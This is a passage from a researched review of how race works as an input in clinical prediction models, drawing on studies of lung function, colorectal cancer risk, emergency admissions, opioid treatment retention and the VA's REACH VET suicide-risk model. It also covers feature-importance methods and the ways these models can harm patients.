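In UK Biobank, the new inputs reduced the error of the model without race from 0.75 to 0.51 liters. The published figures imply that the error of the model with race hardly changed, from about 0.39 to 0.38 liters. So for Black participants, the new inputs mostly supplied information the model could already get from race.

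Adding immigration status reduced the contribution of race the most, but the two are closely related in UK Biobank, where about 70% of Black participants were immigrants, compared with 4% of White participants. Part of that drop may therefore come from replacing one proxy with another. Only the smaller drop, from 47.4% to 40.3%, clearly comes from body measurements.

The American results are less consistent. Adding waist circumference to the model made race almost useless as a predictor, but adding immigration status made race useful again. Only 15% of Black participants in NHANES were immigrants, so what a model trained in Britain learned about immigration status may not have applied to them.

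NHANES did not measure sitting height in 2007–08, so the researchers estimated it with a model that used race as an input. The supposedly race-free predictions for these participants therefore contained some information about race. This may partly explain why sitting height accounted for 26% of the difference in lung volume between Black and White participants in NHANES but only 8% in UK Biobank.

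Current exposure to smoke and air pollution was correlated with lung function but explained almost none of the racial differences. This is weak evidence against pollution as a cause. Shah and colleagues point out that current exposure may be a poor guide to lifetime exposure, especially in childhood, when the lungs are growing. They also treated missing exposure data as no exposure. Both problems mean a low *r* in the formula above, which would leave most of the weight on race even if pollution were the whole explanation. Race would also keep most of the weight if the cause were genetic, so this study can't distinguish between the two.

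### When family history is less informative for one group

Records can be less reliable for one racial group than another, and some researchers consider this a reason to include race in a model. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) makes this argument about colorectal cancer. Doctors often screen people earlier or more frequently if a relative has had the disease. But earlier studies found that White patients' family histories are better known and better documented. A Black patient's record may show no family history because nobody asked or the patient didn't know, so the entry is weaker evidence of low risk than it would be for a White patient.

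A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it will underestimate the risk of Black patients with no family history on file. A model with race can learn a separate weight for each group.

In theory, knowing a patient's group can improve a prediction when a measurement is less reliable in one group than in another. Suppose groups A and B have the same average exposure to some cause of illness, but the measurement's reliability is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. If a patient's reading is two units below average, the best estimate of the true exposure is 1.6 units below average in A but only 0.8 in B. If the reading is two units above average, the estimates are 1.6 and 0.8 units above. Knowing the group therefore raises some predictions and lowers others, but the average change is zero.

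Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from a study in 12 southeastern states, which recruited most participants at community health centers. About 69% of the participants were Black and the rest were White. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

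The researchers trained two logistic regressions to predict colorectal cancer within ten years. Both used age, sex, past screening and habits such as smoking. One also used race, and allowed the weight of family history to differ between the groups. The model without race gave everyone with a known family history 1.26 times the odds of cancer. The other model's coefficients give these odds, relative to a White person with no known family history and the same other inputs:

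| | No known family history | Known family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

Family history strongly predicted cancer for White participants but barely did for Black participants. Including race barely improved the AUROC, which rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall. The gain in calibration matters more. Without race, the model underestimated cancer risk among Black participants and overestimated it among White participants, and including race improved the predictions for both. Including race also raised the share of Black participants in the half of participants at highest predicted risk, from 66.1% to 74.4%. If doctors used the model to decide whom to screen, they would screen fewer Black patients with race removed.

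These results are good evidence that race can improve a model trained on imperfect data, but weaker evidence that missing family histories are the reason. Few people have a relative with colorectal cancer, so even if many of these family histories are missing from the records, the patients affected make up a small part of the group with no known history. Suppose a family history multiplies the odds by 1.8 in both groups, and 10% of Black participants with no known family history actually have one. The measured odds ratio would fall only to about 1.8 / (1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 1.67. The study's confidence interval for Black participants is 0.75 to 1.34. For missing histories alone to lower the odds ratio even to 1.34, about 43% of Black participants with no known family history would need to have one.

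Something besides missing reports probably helped weaken the association. False reports of a family history would weaken it much more than missing reports do. Chance could also matter, since the average rate would produce only about 48 cancers among the roughly 3,200 Black participants with a known family history. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several kinds of misreporting. Their results held when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer or combined it with "yes", and when they adjusted for education, income and insurance.

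The higher share of Black participants in the high-risk half also probably has little to do with family history. About 94% of Black participants had no known family history, and the model gave them 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants. Zink and colleagues say this difference likely has several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. Race in this model is mainly a proxy for those causes.

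The correction also disadvantages Black patients with good records. If a Black woman knows for certain that her mother had colorectal cancer, the model gives her almost the same risk as if she had no family history, because other Black participants' reports were uninformative. A direct measure of how reliable each patient's family history is, such as whether a doctor asked about it, might avoid this.

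### Which patients have less complete records?

Whether a race correction of this kind makes sense depends on how much record quality differs between groups, and the evidence is mixed. Family history shows some of the largest gaps. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary-care patients. At the University of Utah's health system, 42.8% of White patients but only 17.3% of Black patients had any family history of cancer on file. At New York University's, the figures were 33.8% and 24.4%. The New York records also differed by language, with 31.1% of English speakers having such an entry, compared with 15.1% of Spanish speakers.

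Some patients without an entry may have no relatives with cancer. The share of patients with a family history of any kind differed less by race, at 70.8% versus 54.3% in Utah and 69.5% versus 64.1% in New York.

Gaps like these don't always change who gets care. Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, studied software that searches the records of the same two health systems for patients who may have a hereditary cancer risk. Black and White patients met its criteria at similar rates after adjustment for other factors. But the study left out everyone with no family history of cancer on file, so it could not detect the effect of the largest gap. Among the remaining patients in Utah, those whose records included a relative's age at diagnosis were 3.5 times as likely to meet the criteria as those whose records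 named only the relative and the type of cancer.

In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues tested a model that helps nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first. The model uses the list of medical problems in a patient's record, but not race. When patients arrived, this list was empty about equally often for Black patients (35.6% of visits) and White patients (36.3%).

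The researchers replaced each list with the fuller version from the end of the visit and ran the model again. The AUROC for predicting admission rose by about the same amount for both groups, from 0.773 to 0.830 for Black patients and from 0.741 to 0.799 for White patients. However, the test misses gaps that staff didn't notice. At the end of the visit, 24.1% of Black patients' lists were still empty, compared with about 20% of White patients' lists. Black patients were also more likely to leave before seeing a clinician.

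Doctors sometimes test minority patients as often as other patients. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis in Boston. Lactate, a blood marker of sepsis severity, was recorded about equally often for every racial group. Black patients had slightly higher odds of being tested on the first day (odds ratio 1.19), and repeat tests were about equally frequent.

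Among people with type 2 diabetes in Florida, White patients had less complete records than Black or Hispanic patients. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, compared medical records with insurance claims, which also cover visits to other providers. Among 24,043 patients, the records captured at least a fifth of care for 19.5% of White, 34.5% of Black and 39.1% of Hispanic patients. Insurance explains part of this, because records were more complete for people on Medicaid. But even among people on Medicaid, White patients were the least likely of the three groups to have records that complete.

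Poverty may matter more than race in some places. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviews research in which 41% of children with asthma from poorer families had missing records, compared with 24% of those from better-off families.

It's also unclear whether patients with no race on file are missing other data. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model for predicting hospital use in which patients of unknown race were missing 17% of their data, although most inputs were missing for less than 5% of patients overall. But in Utah, 92.9% of patients with no race on file had some family history recorded, a higher share than in any racial group.

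In the Florida data, smoking status was unknown for 81% of the diabetes patients. If smoking rates differ between groups, a model trained on those records could give race some of the weight that belongs to smoking, even if smoking status is missing equally often in every group. The argument about family history depends on uneven records, but the formula for the race coefficient also applies when records are equally bad for everyone.

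Choosing only patients with complete records for training, an obvious remedy, can introduce another bias. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, found that illnesses and prescriptions were misclassified less often in more complete records, and trained a model to identify patients with such records. The first version was biased against Hispanic patients, so it could have excluded some whose records were complete. The researchers then substantially reduced the bias.

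### Why a useful proxy can fail elsewhere

In the pollution example, race improves the predictions but does not cause breathlessness. Cleaner air would reduce breathlessness in both groups. If a member of group B had grown up in clean air, the model would still add 0.4 points to that person's score because others in the group were exposed to pollution.

The size of the race coefficient also depends on where the data come from. Of the three numbers in the formula, only *b* describes how pollution affects the body, while the other two describe the particular population and records the data came from. At a hospital where both groups had the same exposure, the model would predict a 0.4-point difference that didn't exist.

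Better records could also cause problems. If the original hospital started measuring exposure perfectly, the old model's average prediction for each group would still be right. But it would underestimate the scores of the most exposed patients in both groups, because it adds only 1.2 points per unit of exposure instead of 2. The developers would have to retrain the model to benefit fully from the better data.

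The lung models failed in this way when Shah and colleagues moved them from Britain to the United States. For Asian participants in UK Biobank, adding race to a model with only age, sex and height reduced the error by 48.3%. In NHANES, adding race to the same inputs increased the error by 1.8%, and adding it to the full set of inputs increased the error by 19.3%. The American figures are imprecise because there were only 89 Asian participants, but a plausible reason for the failure is that the two countries define "Asian" differently. People in Britain mostly use the word for those with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while the American category also includes many people of Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese background.

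The results were even worse for Hispanic participants. UK Biobank had no Hispanic category, so the researchers had to code them as "Other", and adding race then increased the error for them by 22.1% in the simplest model and 35.6% in the model with waist circumference. The increase was only 4.0% in the model with immigration status, but adding immigration status had already raised their average error from 0.38 to 0.55 liters before race was included.

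## How much does race change the predictions of trained models?

Adding race to a model can change which patients it flags, even when overall accuracy stays almost the same. The clearest example comes from Licoppe and colleagues, who trained neural networks to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit.

The researchers used 376,211 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. The inputs were age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, time and mode of arrival, and the urgency rating from triage. The hospital's records contained 33 different race entries. They kept the first word of each, so "Black/Cape Verdean" became "Black", and sorted the results into five groups.

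Training a neural network involves chance, so two networks with the same design can make different predictions. To avoid mistaking such differences for an effect of race, Licoppe and colleagues trained the networks in pairs, one with race and one without. Both started from the same values, apart from the extra ones needed for race, and were trained on data from the same patients in the same order. The researchers repeated this 50 times, averaged the predictions, and tested them on 112,864 visits kept out of training.

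Race hardly affected the usual overall measures. The AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.839, and accuracy stayed at 76.8%. Race had modest SHAP values, far below those of the main complaint. The results for each group look quite different.

| Group | Admitted | Average shift from adding race | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | +1.9 points | 0.647 | 0.654 |
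| Black | 28.4% | −3.1 points | 0.535 | 0.432 |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | −5.0 points | 0.489 | 0.389 |
| Other | 30.2% | −1.0 points | 0.584 | 0.552 |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points | 0.580 | 0.545 |

The paper's abstract gives different shifts, such as +3.2 points for White patients and −1.5 for Black patients. These figures come from a later test in which the researchers made the groups equal in size.

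With race included, the network missed about 735 more of the 7,113 Black patients whom the hospital admitted, and about 234 more of the 2,360 Hispanic patients. It also raised about 770 fewer false alarms for Black patients and 310 fewer for Hispanic patients. Because the drop in false alarms was larger than the rise in missed admissions, accuracy rose slightly for both groups even though sensitivity fell by ten percentage points.

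A shift of three points can have such a large effect because a patient is either flagged or not. If the threshold is 50%, a patient whose predicted risk drops from 52% to 48% loses the flag. The same change in the odds also moves a moderate risk more than a very low one, as in the earlier invented readmission model. The average shift therefore understates the change for borderline patients, whose flags could change.

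The other inputs already accounted for most of the difference between groups. The hospital admitted White patients 15.1 percentage points more often than Black patients, and adding race widened the gap between their average predictions by 5.0 points. If the network with race matched the real admission rates, the network without race predicted a gap of about 10 points, two-thirds of the real one, from inputs such as age and main complaint.

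### Equal groups and shuffled labels

White patients made up 58.5% of the visits, so Licoppe and colleagues checked whether this imbalance explained the result. They copied randomly chosen visits from the other groups until all five were the same size, then retrained the networks. In another test, they shuffled the race labels among patients before running the finished network.

| Average shift, in points | White | Black | Hispanic | Other | Asian |
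|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | +1.9 | −3.1 | −5.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Equal groups | +3.2 | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Equal groups, shuffled labels | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

Using equal groups hardly changed the differences between races, although the researchers conclude that the effect persisted for White, Black and Hispanic patients and became negligible for the other two groups. Adding race separated White from Black patients by 5.0 points in the original data and 4.7 in the equal groups, and White from Asian patients by 3.1 and 2.7. The main change was in the point of comparison, which is the prediction of a network without race. That network predicts roughly the average for everyone with similar records, and most of those people were White in the original data. With equal groups, the average is lower, further from the White rate and closer to the others.

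With the race labels shuffled, the network still raised or lowered each patient's predicted risk according to the assigned label. But every group now had the same random mix of labels, so the changes canceled out in the group averages. This confirms that the original shifts came from the race column and not from some other difference between the paired networks.

Licoppe and colleagues also describe several shifts as large by Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by a standard deviation. A value of 1.00 for a shift of 1.9 points implies a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The predicted risks must vary far more than that from patient to patient, probably by over 20 points. The researchers seem to have divided by the spread of the shifts instead. If so, a high value means that race shifted the predictions for most patients in a group in the same direction, but not necessarily by much.

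### Predicting a past decision

The lower sensitivity doesn't prove that race made the predictions less accurate. Calibration looked good in every group with either network, but their average predictions for Hispanic patients differ by five points, so they can't both be right. The network with race is probably closer to what the hospital did, because a separate input for each group lets it easily match each group's past admission rate.

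Whether a patient was admitted is a poor measure of whether they needed to be. Doctors may have sent home some Black and Hispanic patients whom they should have admitted, and some patients refuse admission or insist on it. A network that learns these decisions accurately will repeat them. The data can't show whether Black and Hispanic patients needed admission less often or were less likely to get it when they did. Race may also be a proxy for income, housing or insurance, which the data barely cover.

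The study has other limits. It covers one hospital, and the researchers divided the data by visit, so some patients appear in both the training and test data. These patients had higher admission rates than the other test patients, although this was true in every racial group.

The researchers also used the race field as the hospital had recorded it. They acknowledge that keeping only the first word may have misclassified people, particularly those with more than one identity. An entry such as "Unable to obtain" would end up in "Other", unless they had already dropped it as missing. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) used records from the same Boston hospital but grouped the detailed entries by US census guidelines, so the two teams could put the same patient in different groups. Licoppe and colleagues did not vary the quality of the race records,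 so their results measure the weight of race with any recording errors included.

### False alarms in opioid treatment

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues found the same contrast between overall accuracy and errors by group in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026). They studied only Black and White patients, using 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States that ended between 2015 and 2019.

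Their models predicted whether a patient would drop out, according to the recorded reason for leaving, and whether treatment would last more than 180 days. Someone who stops coming after a year counts as positive for both outcomes. The table gives the results for the most accurate type of model, which combines many small decision trees.

| Outcome | Race included | AUROC | False positives, White | False positives, Black | Gap |
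|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping out | No | 0.688 | 31.9% | 47.5% | 15.6 points |
| Dropping out | Yes | 0.689 | 30.1% | 56.9% | 26.8 points |
| Over 180 days | No | 0.682 | 12.2% | 23.4% | 11.2 points |
| Over 180 days | Yes | 0.684 | 11.6% | 26.6% | 15.0 points |

A false positive for dropping out means the model wrongly predicted that a patient would quit, which may lead to unwanted monitoring. For the 180-day outcome, it means the model wrongly predicted that a patient would stay, and a clinic might then offer too little support. Including race widened both gaps in all four types of model tested, but changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.002.

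The gap for dropping out is surprisingly large, given that the underlying difference was small. About 60% of Black patients dropped out, compared with 53% of White patients. The models' weak performance probably explains much of the gap. A model with an AUROC below 0.7 can't separate patients well, so many of them have predicted risks close to both the average and the threshold. A small shift in predicted risk in one direction then moves many patients across the threshold.

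Adding race lowered the predicted rate of admission for Black patients in Boston and raised their predicted rate of dropout in opioid treatment. Both changes moved the predictions towards the rates in the training data, where Black patients had fewer admissions and more dropouts.

Including race can also narrow a gap between groups. In *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, a study of which children were likely to be placed outside their homes, adding race to a regression with a penalty on large weights made its performance more similar for Black and White children. In the lung-function models described earlier, Shah and colleagues found that race often reduced the average error substantially for Black participants, but never by more than 3.0% for White participants. A single figure for the whole population would have hidden most of that benefit,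 just as the AUROC hid the drawbacks in Boston.

### Does a model rely on race equally for everyone?

An earlier study suggests that models' reliance on race varies by patient group. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict death in hospital from 43,005 intensive-care stays at the same Boston hospital. They used about a dozen methods to score each input's importance in four networks, then ranked the inputs by their average score among the patients in each group. Ethnicity ranked highest for White patients in all four networks.

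This is weak evidence, because the way the study coded ethnicity may have produced the pattern. The study treated ethnicity as a single input with five values. If it numbered the categories alphabetically, White would have the highest number. Several of the methods scale an input's importance by the distance between the patient's value and a baseline near zero, so they would tend to give the highest-numbered category the most importance. The study's other results fit this explanation, since sex ranked highest for men ("male" comes after "female" alphabetically) and age ranked highest for the oldest patients.

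When comparing groups, Meng and colleagues dropped patients whose race entries were unclear, such as "Unknown" or "Unable to obtain". In older data from this hospital, intensive-care patients of unknown race had the highest death rate of any group. The comparison therefore leaves out the patients for whom the race field might have mattered most.

The Boston emergency data don't have the coding problem, because Licoppe and colleagues used separate yes-or-no inputs and measured shifts directly. Those shifts also differed between groups, from about one point for "Other" to five for Hispanic patients. Part of the difference arises because the largest group dominates the average, so a model without race already predicts close to that group's rate, and adding race changes its predictions less.

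### Why importance measures disagree

In the opioid study, SHAP values suggested that the model relied heavily on race to predict dropping out, but removing race barely changed the AUROC. Both can be true because other inputs carry some of the same information as race.

Suppose a model predicts a health score from race and a neighborhood score. Race is coded as +1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half. The neighborhood score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with race is 0.8. Both inputs have a coefficient of 0.5.

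| Measure | Result for race |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.5, the same as for the neighborhood score |
| Shuffle the race column | Average squared error rises by 0.50 |
| Remove race and retrain | Average squared error rises by 0.09 |

Shuffling the race column measures how much an existing model uses race. In this example, the model keeps using the shuffled values and makes large errors. If the analyst instead removes race and retrains the model, the neighborhood coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and makes up for most of the loss, so this test measures only what race adds to the other predictors. The tiny changes in AUROC in the Boston and opioid studies come from retraining without race, so they are weak evidence of how much the models that included race used it.

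Statisticians have found the same problem outside medicine. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that, on credit data, removing an input and refitting the model can score strong but overlapping inputs below a weaker input that overlaps with no others. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found in simulations that most measures based on leaving out one input understate the importance of correlated inputs.

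Some versions of SHAP have the opposite weakness and can credit an input that the model doesn't use. SHAP estimates what the model would predict if it knew only some of the inputs, then credits each input with the change in the prediction when it becomes known. One version fills in the unknown inputs with values typical of similar patients. In the example above, suppose a different model ignores race and uses only the neighborhood score, with a coefficient of 1. This version of SHAP would still credit race with 0.4 points up or down, because knowing a patient's race helps to guess the neighborhood score. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) derives the general result that an input with a coefficient of zero can receive nearly as much credit as the one the model uses.

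When two inputs are highly correlated, SHAP may also split the credit between them or give them opposite signs, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining the same model with a different random seed can reverse which input ranks first, and that 68% of 77 public datasets showed this instability. The paper proves that when inputs overlap enough, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay stable when the model is retrained, and put every input in order. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but inputs that carry the same information then tie.

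The choice of race categories can also change the SHAP importance of race. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used census data from Virginia to predict income and public health insurance. Merging White people with either Black or Asian people in one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. They calculated this importance by adding the SHAP values of all the one-hot columns for race, as did Licoppe and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.

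Meng and colleagues tested methods that rank a model's inputs by importance. They replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest with uninformative values, retrained the network, and measured how fast its performance fell. Performance should fall faster when the ranking is better. For their most accurate network, ranking inputs by the effect of shuffling them was no better than ranking them at random, although some versions of SHAP did better. An importance score for race is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it and which other inputs the model had.

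### Statistically significant but unimportant

In *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2024) report that two methods gave different results on whether to keep race as a predictor. They studied 7,490 people in Singapore whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and started again after resuscitation. They aimed to predict who would survive for 30 days or until discharge, and 15.4% did.

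The researchers first used a standard stepwise method, which starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time as long as each removal improves a score that balances fit against complexity. This method kept 11 of 20 inputs, including race. In the resulting model, Malay patients had 0.64 times the odds of survival of similar Chinese patients, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.86. If a Chinese patient's estimated chance of survival is 30%, the estimate for a similar Malay patient is about 21.5%.

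They then asked whether race mattered across many good models instead of only the best one. They generated 250 logistic regressions whose prediction error was within 5% of the best model's, measured each input's importance in every model, and pooled the results. The interval for race's pooled importance included zero. They removed race and six other inputs whose intervals also included zero, then ran the stepwise method again and got a model with nine inputs. Its AUROC on new patients was 0.861, compared with 0.860 for the model with race.

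Ning and colleagues consider this a good reason to leave race out. It is reasonable evidence that a model can rank these patients equally well without race, but the two models also differ in their other inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race. Race may also still have affected individual patients' estimates. A coefficient that lowers a Malay patient's estimate by more than eight points can have little effect on the overall error when only 16% of patients are Malay.

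The 5% allowance also makes the average importance of race uncertain if leaving out race raises the error by much less than 5%, because the 250 models can then include some that use race heavily and others that barely use it. The method is good at finding inputs a model could do without, which makes it less suited to measuring how much a particular model depends on them.

*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, which introduced the method, found the same pattern in criminal records. Race seemed important for predicting reoffending within two years when the researchers applied SHAP to the single best model, but it was not significant across 350 models that were nearly as good.

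### The missing experiment

None of these researchers varied the quality of the race field, so their results can't show whether bad records give race extra weight. Some results suggest that recording matters. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes four models that predict readmission after colorectal cancer surgery. On one common fairness test, the models passed when Black patients were compared with White patients and failed only for "Other", a group of under 6% of patients that may have included people whose race was recorded wrongly or not at all. But the group's small size or mix of people could also explain the failure.

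A direct experiment would start with records in which race is reliable, introduce known errors into the race field, retrain the model each time, and measure how much weight it gives race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used this approach on a related question. The study trained models to predict patients' race from heart ultrasounds, selecting training patients so that race and sex were increasingly correlated. At one step, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. When sex was matched across racial groups, the AUROC for predicting race was 0.57. As those shares approached 100%, it rose towards 0.84, the model's AUROC for predicting sex.

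For the race field, the arithmetic in earlier sections predicts what each kind of damage should do.

| Damage before training | Expected weight of race |
|---|---|
| Random errors between two groups | Falls, most for the smaller group |
| Minority patients without the outcome recorded as majority | Rises |
| Race left blank mainly for the sickest patients | Rises for "unknown", may fall or reverse for other groups |
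| Two minority groups confused with each other | Rises for one of them in some cases |
| Different codes at hospitals with different outcome rates | Rises for the codes that identify a hospital |
| All labels shuffled | Near zero, apart from chance |

The last row is a control. Licoppe and colleagues shuffled the race labels only after training, when their network had already learned how much to use race. Shuffling them before training would show how much weight a model gives to a meaningless race field, and any real effect has to exceed that amount.

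An experiment that adds errors to patients' race records should use realistic ones. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, a study of births in Florida, found that error rates varied widely between hospitals. Across the state, the errors seriously distorted rates of severe complications only for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Within individual hospitals, they made the rates look too low for White, Asian and Pacific Islander, and especially Hispanic patients. Applying one error rate everywhere would not reproduce this pattern, so the researchers should add more errors to some hospitals' records than to others.

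They would also need to keep the original entries and use them to report the results, because the average shift for people who actually belong to a minority matters more to patients than the average for people recorded as minority. The two averages will differ if, for example, 20% of minority patients have the wrong label.

A badly recorded race field is a noisy measurement, so a model will move some of its weight to inputs that overlap with race, such as language or neighborhood. The coefficient for race could then fall by half while the difference between racial groups' predictions stayed almost the same. Researchers should therefore report the coefficient, how much adding race changes the predictions, and the total difference between groups' predictions, along with each group's calibration and sensitivity.

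Testing five kinds of damage at four levels, with 50 repeats of each, would mean training 1,000 small networks. That is about ten times as many as Licoppe and colleagues needed for their main comparison, but it would still take little computing. Finding the data would be harder. The surveys that compared hospital entries with families' own answers covered only 4,333 children in Michigan and 561 in Kansas City. Researchers could instead add artificial errors to a large hospital database, but they would have to treat its existing entries as correct.

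## How do these models harm patients or reinforce stereotypes?

A model that uses race can harm patients by changing who gets care, and it can reinforce stereotypes by making a group difference look like a medical fact. Stereotyping means treating a group's average, or an artifact of record-keeping, as a trait of an individual. The invented pollution model does this when it applies group B's average to a patient who grew up in clean air. A doctor who concluded from gaps in the race field that a group's members were hardy would also be stereotyping.

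Most of the evidence covers only some of the steps between a prediction and harm to a patient. Researchers have measured how race changes predictions and how biased advice changes clinicians' choices about fictitious patients. None of the studies below followed real patients to see whether the weight a model gave to race made them sicker.

### A score that crosses a threshold

A patient can miss out on a bed, a test or a phone call if a small change in their score moves it across the threshold at which the hospital acts. The Boston emergency model failed to predict more Black and Hispanic patients' admissions when it used race, but this harm was simulated because the model was used only for research and didn't affect anyone's care.

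In the best-known study of a system in real use, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used algorithm for assigning extra care gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. The algorithm did not take race as an input, but it used past spending as a measure of illness, and hospitals had spent less on the Black patients. The study measured the difference in who qualified for extra care, but not what happened to patients' health afterwards.

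### The veterans' suicide-risk model

REACH VET is a suicide-risk model that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced in its national health system in 2017. The model used race as a predictor, and its coefficients are public. Every month it scores about six million patients, and a coordinator alerts the clinicians of the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk. The clinicians then review the treatment and contact the veteran. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists "Race" and "Race/Ethnicity" among the model's 61 variables.

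The coefficients come from slides by the Veterans Health Administration (2017), the VA's healthcare arm. Some rows below add several coefficients together because one event can count more than once. For example, an attempt in the past month also counts as an attempt in the past six months and the past 18 months.

| Input | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| "rwhite" | +0.58 |
| "rnwhite" | −0.12 |
| Male | +0.46 |
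| Depression diagnosis in the past year | +0.52 |
| Substance use disorder in the past two years | +0.22 |
| Suicide attempt 7 to 18 months ago | +0.56 |
| Suicide attempt in the past month | +1.11 |

The slides don't define the two race labels. If "rnwhite" means non-White, the reference group is probably patients with no recorded race, and a White veteran has about twice the odds of a non-White veteran with the same other inputs. If it means non-Hispanic White, the odds ratio between non-Hispanic White and non-White veterans is about 1.6.

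Either way, race had a lot of weight. On the first reading, a non-White veteran with both depression and a substance use disorder would score barely higher than a White veteran with neither. How well race was recorded would matter too, because leaving a White veteran's race blank would cut the predicted odds by 44%.

The weights drew criticism after the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, published an investigation in The Markup, *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, told reporters that being a man, and especially a White man, predicted suicide better than clinical factors known to affect women. Military sexual trauma, which about one in three women report to the VA, was left out of the model on the grounds that other variables were more predictive.

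Miller's defense may well be correct on average, but it is of little use in judging any one veteran's risk. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients a month died by suicide, and only 3.4 of them were among the roughly 6,300 whom the model ranked as high-risk. The model missed 98.1% of the deaths, and more than 99.9% of the patients it flagged did not die by suicide in the following month.

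If the race terms kept a veteran off the list, that veteran likely missed out on extra care and a slightly lower chance of a suicide attempt. The VA's own study, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, linked the program to more outpatient appointments, more safety plans and fewer psychiatric admissions. Harris and colleagues put the reduction in documented suicide attempts at 5% and note that the evaluation found no effect on deaths.

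The number of veterans who lost a place this way is unknown. Harm to non-White veterans follows arithmetically from the model's coefficients, but nobody has published a measurement of it. The VA declined to release data on flagged veterans to the Fuller Project without a formal records request. In 2022, GAO listed studies of the model's accuracy and the program's effects by race as still under way.

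The VA began using a second version of the model in 2025. Officials confirmed in GovExec's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025) that it takes account of military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. A Military.com article, *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), reports that the new version also drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the new model, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, mentions 650 clinical, demographic and area-level predictors and "equitable performance across demographic groups". It doesn't list the predictors or give results for each group, so the claim that race was removed rests for now on the Military.com article.

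Better clinical information might do more than any change to the race terms. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who cut the original model from 381 variables to 61, argued this in GovExec's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). He said that applying a different model to recently hospitalized veterans would reach three times as many of those who die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

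### What an explanation screen suggests

Some software shows clinicians which inputs raised or lowered a patient's score. If the screen lists "Race: Black" next to diabetes and high blood pressure, a doctor may think race is also a fact about the patient's body. The screen would not show that the weight on race came from polluted neighborhoods, missing family histories or the way race was recorded at registration.

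Reading the REACH VET coefficients as causal effects can be badly misleading. Homelessness in the past two years *lowers* a veteran's score by 0.12, and a statin prescription in the past year lowers it by 0.14. Nobody would conclude that homelessness protects people from suicide. Its coefficient is probably negative because psychiatric admissions, emergency visits and other inputs already account for the danger that homeless veterans face. The race coefficients come from the same regression, so a causal reading of them is just as suspect, but people who already believe in inborn racial differences may find it easier to accept.

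The VA seems to have anticipated this problem. It told staff in its slides that the strategy's value lay in identifying individuals at risk, "not in identifying risk factors".

So far, harm by this route has been argued but not demonstrated. A fairly simple test would be to show clinicians the same patient and score, list race as a contributing factor for half of the clinicians, and ask them all what they think caused the illness and what they would do about it.

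### Do clinicians follow biased advice?

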